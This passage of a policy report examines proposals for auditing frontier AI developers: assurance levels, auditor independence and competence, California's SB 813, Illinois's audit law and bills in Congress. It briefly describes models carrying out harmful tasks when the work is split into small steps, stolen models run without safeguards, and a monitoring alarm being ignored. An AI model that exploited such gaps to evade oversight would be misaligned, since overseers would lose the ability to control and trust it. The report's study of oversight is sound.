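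The two groups overlap, since one of the 48 authors works at Fathom. Others work at organisations that could win auditing work if the idea is adopted, including METR, Apollo and Transluce.

### Why audit the company and not only its models

The paper defines frontier AI auditing as an outsider verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

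*Frontier AI Auditing* describes four ways in which an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the company:

- The auditor examines the best-known product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or the model's instructions after the audit.
- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe together. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out when other software splits the job into small steps.
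- The public product is secure, but the computers that store the model are not. A thief who copies the model can run it without any safeguards.

The break-ins of 2026 support this argument because an audit limited to the products on sale would have missed the tests in which they happened. The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. They would ask how many chips the company has, what it uses them for, and who can approve an exception to a safety rule.

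### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor checked and how much it simply accepted. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level and duration | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Most of what the company says, including that its documents match its practice | Standard tests found no dangerous ability or glaring gap in this system |
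| AAL-2, moderate: months | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of training and test logs; computing records; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving it | The company ran the tests it described and followed its rules where the auditor looked |
| AAL-3, high: years | Every model in full, the training data, and any decision or process; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | There was no large undisclosed training run, and most concealment would have come to light |
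| AAL-4, very high: continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | That nobody has found an unknown way to evade the checks | The company is complying, even if it has tried to cheat |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The paper estimates that, with enough investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but it describes both dates as uncertain.

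The paper counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI comes closer to AAL-2 in its length and access, but covers only one kind of risk.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that its staff never use an unreleased model without monitoring.

An AAL-1 auditor would read the monitoring policy, interview the person in charge and test the one model under audit. It could report that the policy exists and that nothing it saw contradicted the claim. It would have to take the company's word that other internal models follow the same policy.

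At AAL-2, the auditor could draw 1,000 sessions at random from the logs of internal use and check each for a monitoring record. If every session had one, the unmonitored share would be at most 0.3% by the 3/n rule. For a company with two million sessions a month, that could still mean up to 6,000 unmonitored sessions. The sample also wouldn't cover a model whose use was never logged.

An AAL-3 auditor would look for such a model by accounting for the company's computing power. The accounting has to be very precise, because even a small gap could hide a lot of computing. If the company has 100,000 chips and the auditor can explain 99% of their use over a month, the unexplained 1% equals 1,000 chips running all month, which is enough to run many copies of a model.

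An AAL-4 auditor would assume that the company might have forged its records. It would check the chips themselves, arrive unannounced and offer rewards to employees who reported hidden computing. Few companies would accept this voluntarily. The paper suggests uses such as verifying an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

At every level, the auditor should also ask what happens after an alert. OpenAI's staff let an ExploitGym run continue despite an alarm, yet the company could truthfully have claimed to monitor that run.

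### Findings that lapse

An audit finding can become wrong within days. The paper therefore proposes that each finding state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse automatically when a key condition no longer holds. A material change would suspend or downgrade the finding until the auditor reviews it.

Auditors would look at different things at different intervals. They might examine governance once or twice a year, review each major release or incident as it happened, and use software to watch constantly for changes in a model's behaviour.

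The finding on the monitoring claim might lapse when the company started using a new internal model, opened a data centre or replaced its monitor. Frontier developers make changes like these often, so without continuous monitoring the finding could be suspended more than half the time. Counting fewer changes as "material" would avoid this but could leave an outdated finding in place. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that there is no agreed threshold. Without one, a company that reports its own changes has a reason to call most of them minor.

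### Safeguards for independence

The paper's safeguards mostly come from financial auditing. Auditors would disclose their financial and advisory ties and keep audits separate from consulting. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable auditor. People would also have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Such a cooling-off period would have affected the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic during the study of its speed.

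To avoid losing scarce experts, the paper would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors, but not lead the audit.

Another safeguard limits how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers, all paying the same, would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the current number of frontier labs at roughly five. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms may need other kinds of clients.

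The paper also calls for auditors to stop depending on payments from the companies they audit, and at AAL-3 it would require someone else to pay them. The experiment with Gujarat's pollution auditors is a good reason to take this proposal seriously. Possible payers include insurers, a fund run by a regulator, large business customers, and the whole industry through a levy. The paper recommends none of them because the evidence is limited.

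Insurers have a financial reason to pay for audits because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, but their loss stops at the policy limit. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $2 billion or $200 billion, so it might pay for too little auditing of the worst risks. A levy avoids this problem, though someone would have to set the rate and choose the auditors.

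### Safeguards for competence

No single organisation has all the skills these audits need. The paper proposes that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and subcontract parts of it, or that several organisations form a consortium. To audit the claim about monitoring, an accounting firm might lead while one specialist traces chip use and another tries to get past the monitor.

Under this arrangement, a respectable lead auditor could sign off on work they don't understand. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings personally might help, and the paper cites evidence that such signatures improve financial audits.

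*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes tiered accreditation, with extra endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. The paper proposes an oversight body for the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies in the United States. The new body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and could withdraw the credentials of auditors who did poor work.

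### Fathom's licensed verifiers and California's SB 813

In Fathom's design, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs), which work out how to measure those outcomes. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that technology moves too fast for fixed rules and that "a competitive market of independent verifiers" would work better.

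Fathom sponsored a California bill, SB 813, to put this into practice. Under the original 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI systems. Developers of certified systems would have had a defence against some civil claims, which the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield". Plural Policy, which tracks legislation, describes a 2025 version under which courts would have presumed that these developers had taken reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise.

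The liability shield was meant to give developers a reason to volunteer, but it also made a certificate valuable regardless of how the verifier had reached its verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that granting a broad shield in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

By January 2026, the bill called for a new state commission to designate the verifiers. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) then listed both business groups and critics of business as opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the lawyers' group Consumer Attorneys of California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. By July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) no longer listed the last two as opponents.

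Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops the commission and gives the work to an existing agency, which has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for verifiers. The criteria must cover expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed, but that company may pay the verifier as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

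Hiring a verifier is voluntary. In a lawsuit over harm, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A good audit may therefore help a developer in court, but a judge or jury can give little weight to a poor one. This rule is better than the original shield, though it gives developers less reason to take part.

SB 813 covers all kinds of AI systems, so the vendor of the CV tool could hire a licensed verifier too. On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, CIO Dive reported.

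Other states have also been cautious. Virginia passed a law in April 2026 that orders a study of the idea, though Fathom (2026) welcomed the law as a landmark. Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot.

### Illinois requires audits

On 6 July Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill the legislature sent to the governor applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

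DLA Piper (2026) reports that the auditor must be independent and have appropriate experience, and that the developer must give it all necessary materials. According to the Assembly committee's summary of the bill, the audit report must describe any material departures from the law and the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. State officials can read the full report, but the public gets only a high-level summary.

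California will license verifiers but does not require anyone to use them, while Illinois requires audits but has no comparable licensing scheme. Earlier attempts to require AI audits in California had failed. In a letter opposing an earlier version of AB 1405, trade groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". But companies have little reason to invest in auditing without guaranteed customers, so a state that waits for enough auditors before requiring audits may wait a long time.

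### The bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, CAISI, the federal testing centre, would license verifiers, and large frontier developers would have to hire one for an audit twice a year and show it unredacted records. CAISI would review the audit results and could refer cases to the attorney general. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state AI laws.

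In July the two representatives introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

Anthropic then circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report imminent dangers within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft lets developers pay the evaluators, although in June Anthropic had suggested government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s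 weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now.

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Congress had three major proposals before it by early December: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which removes Bullock's main objection to the June draft.

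The SAFE AI Act departs furthest from private auditing because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The companies could neither choose nor remove them, so they would resemble resident bank examiners much more closely than METR's team at Anthropic does. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give them a reason to find faults before those faults cause damage. This reverses the approach of the original SB 813, whose liability shield would have made developers care mainly about getting the certificate. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

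### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

A company that can choose its verifier has a reason to prefer a lenient one. Freedman would address this by holding verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes, so that careless ones lose their standing when their clients' systems cause harm.

This could work for the CV tool, which makes decisions every day, but it works badly for rare disasters. Suppose each client of a lenient verifier has a 1% chance of a serious incident every year, and each client of a strict verifier has a 0.2% chance. If each verifier has five clients, the lenient one has a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of a clean record after five years. The strict one has a 95% chance, so customers and regulators would usually see two clean records.

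The licensing authority therefore has to inspect the audits. California's verifiers will have to report each year on their methods and on changes to their funding, but SB 813 doesn't require them to hand over their findings. The Great American AI Act's review of audit results was a clear improvement. AVERI's plan for repeat audits would be stricter still, but it depends on an oversight body that doesn't exist yet.

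Government evaluators have no clients to please, but an administration could press them to go easy on a company it favours or be hard on one it dislikes. CAISI's difficulties in 2026 show how easily a government can interfere with its own testers.

### Are there enough qualified people?

*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, including those at government institutes. If ten developers each needed two audits a year, and each audit took ten people three months, the work would require 50 full-time auditors, which seems achievable. Giving each company a permanent AAL-3 team of 20 would require 200, a large share of the field. The paper suggests training academics to help, and warns that audits will be careless if demand exceeds the supply of good auditors.

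Buyers also have trouble telling good auditors from bad ones. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work". Licensing could help, provided the licensing agency knows more than the clients do.

Legal risk may keep some good auditors away. If an audit damages a developer's share price, the developer might sue an auditor that has far less money. Auditors could then avoid the riskiest systems, where they would be most useful. The AVERI paper supports limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as victims can still hold someone responsible.

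The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with so few frontier labs, government assessment might be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. It might also be inexpensive. Assigning ten evaluators to each of five companies, at $500,000 a person including computing, would cost $25 million a year, though CAISI has only about $15 million for all its work. AVERI's paper expresses doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists, and argues that private auditing keeps power over AI from concentrating in one institution.

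### Will checklists replace judgement?

Licensing authorities need criteria they can apply consistently, and auditors under pressure may do just enough to meet those criteria. Illinois is especially vulnerable to this problem because its audits check whether a developer has followed the law, which largely means writing a safety framework and keeping to it. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore get an excellent report.

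*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes fixed goals for audits but flexible methods. Auditors could choose their own measures and widen an investigation if something looked wrong. However, this freedom makes audits harder to compare and lenient auditors harder to detect.

Auditors and their clients often decide together what counts as good. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that this happens "a hundred percent of the time" in her work. The client's knowledge is useful, but a pass is less meaningful if the vendor being audited helps set the pass mark. A public body could set minimum requirements and let the auditor decide what else to check, which is roughly what Fathom wants. California's law requires the agency to set criteria for choosing verifiers, but the safety standards for AI systems in an earlier version were dropped.

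### What would audits cost small developers?

The AVERI paper roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits could cost several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a developer at Illinois's threshold of $500 million in revenue, while even a $300,000 AAL-1 audit would cost 6% of revenue for a start-up with revenue of $5 million.

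A revenue threshold protects small companies, but it can also exempt dangerous ones. Safe Superintelligence, which the paper cites as a developer that may not prioritise selling products, could build a very capable model while earning almost nothing. The paper's own definition is based on capability, so it would cover such a company. It could also cover a start-up that had added important new abilities to someone else's frontier model, and the paper acknowledges that the cost might lead some start-ups to abandon products.

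Small developers could also face overlapping audits. TechNet, a trade association that opposed SB 813, warned that states were adopting similar but incompatible schemes. California's law directs the agency to accept audits done for substantially similar requirements where practicable. The CV tool's vendor would benefit if one good audit satisfied buyers in several states, but other states would have to recognise California's verifiers.
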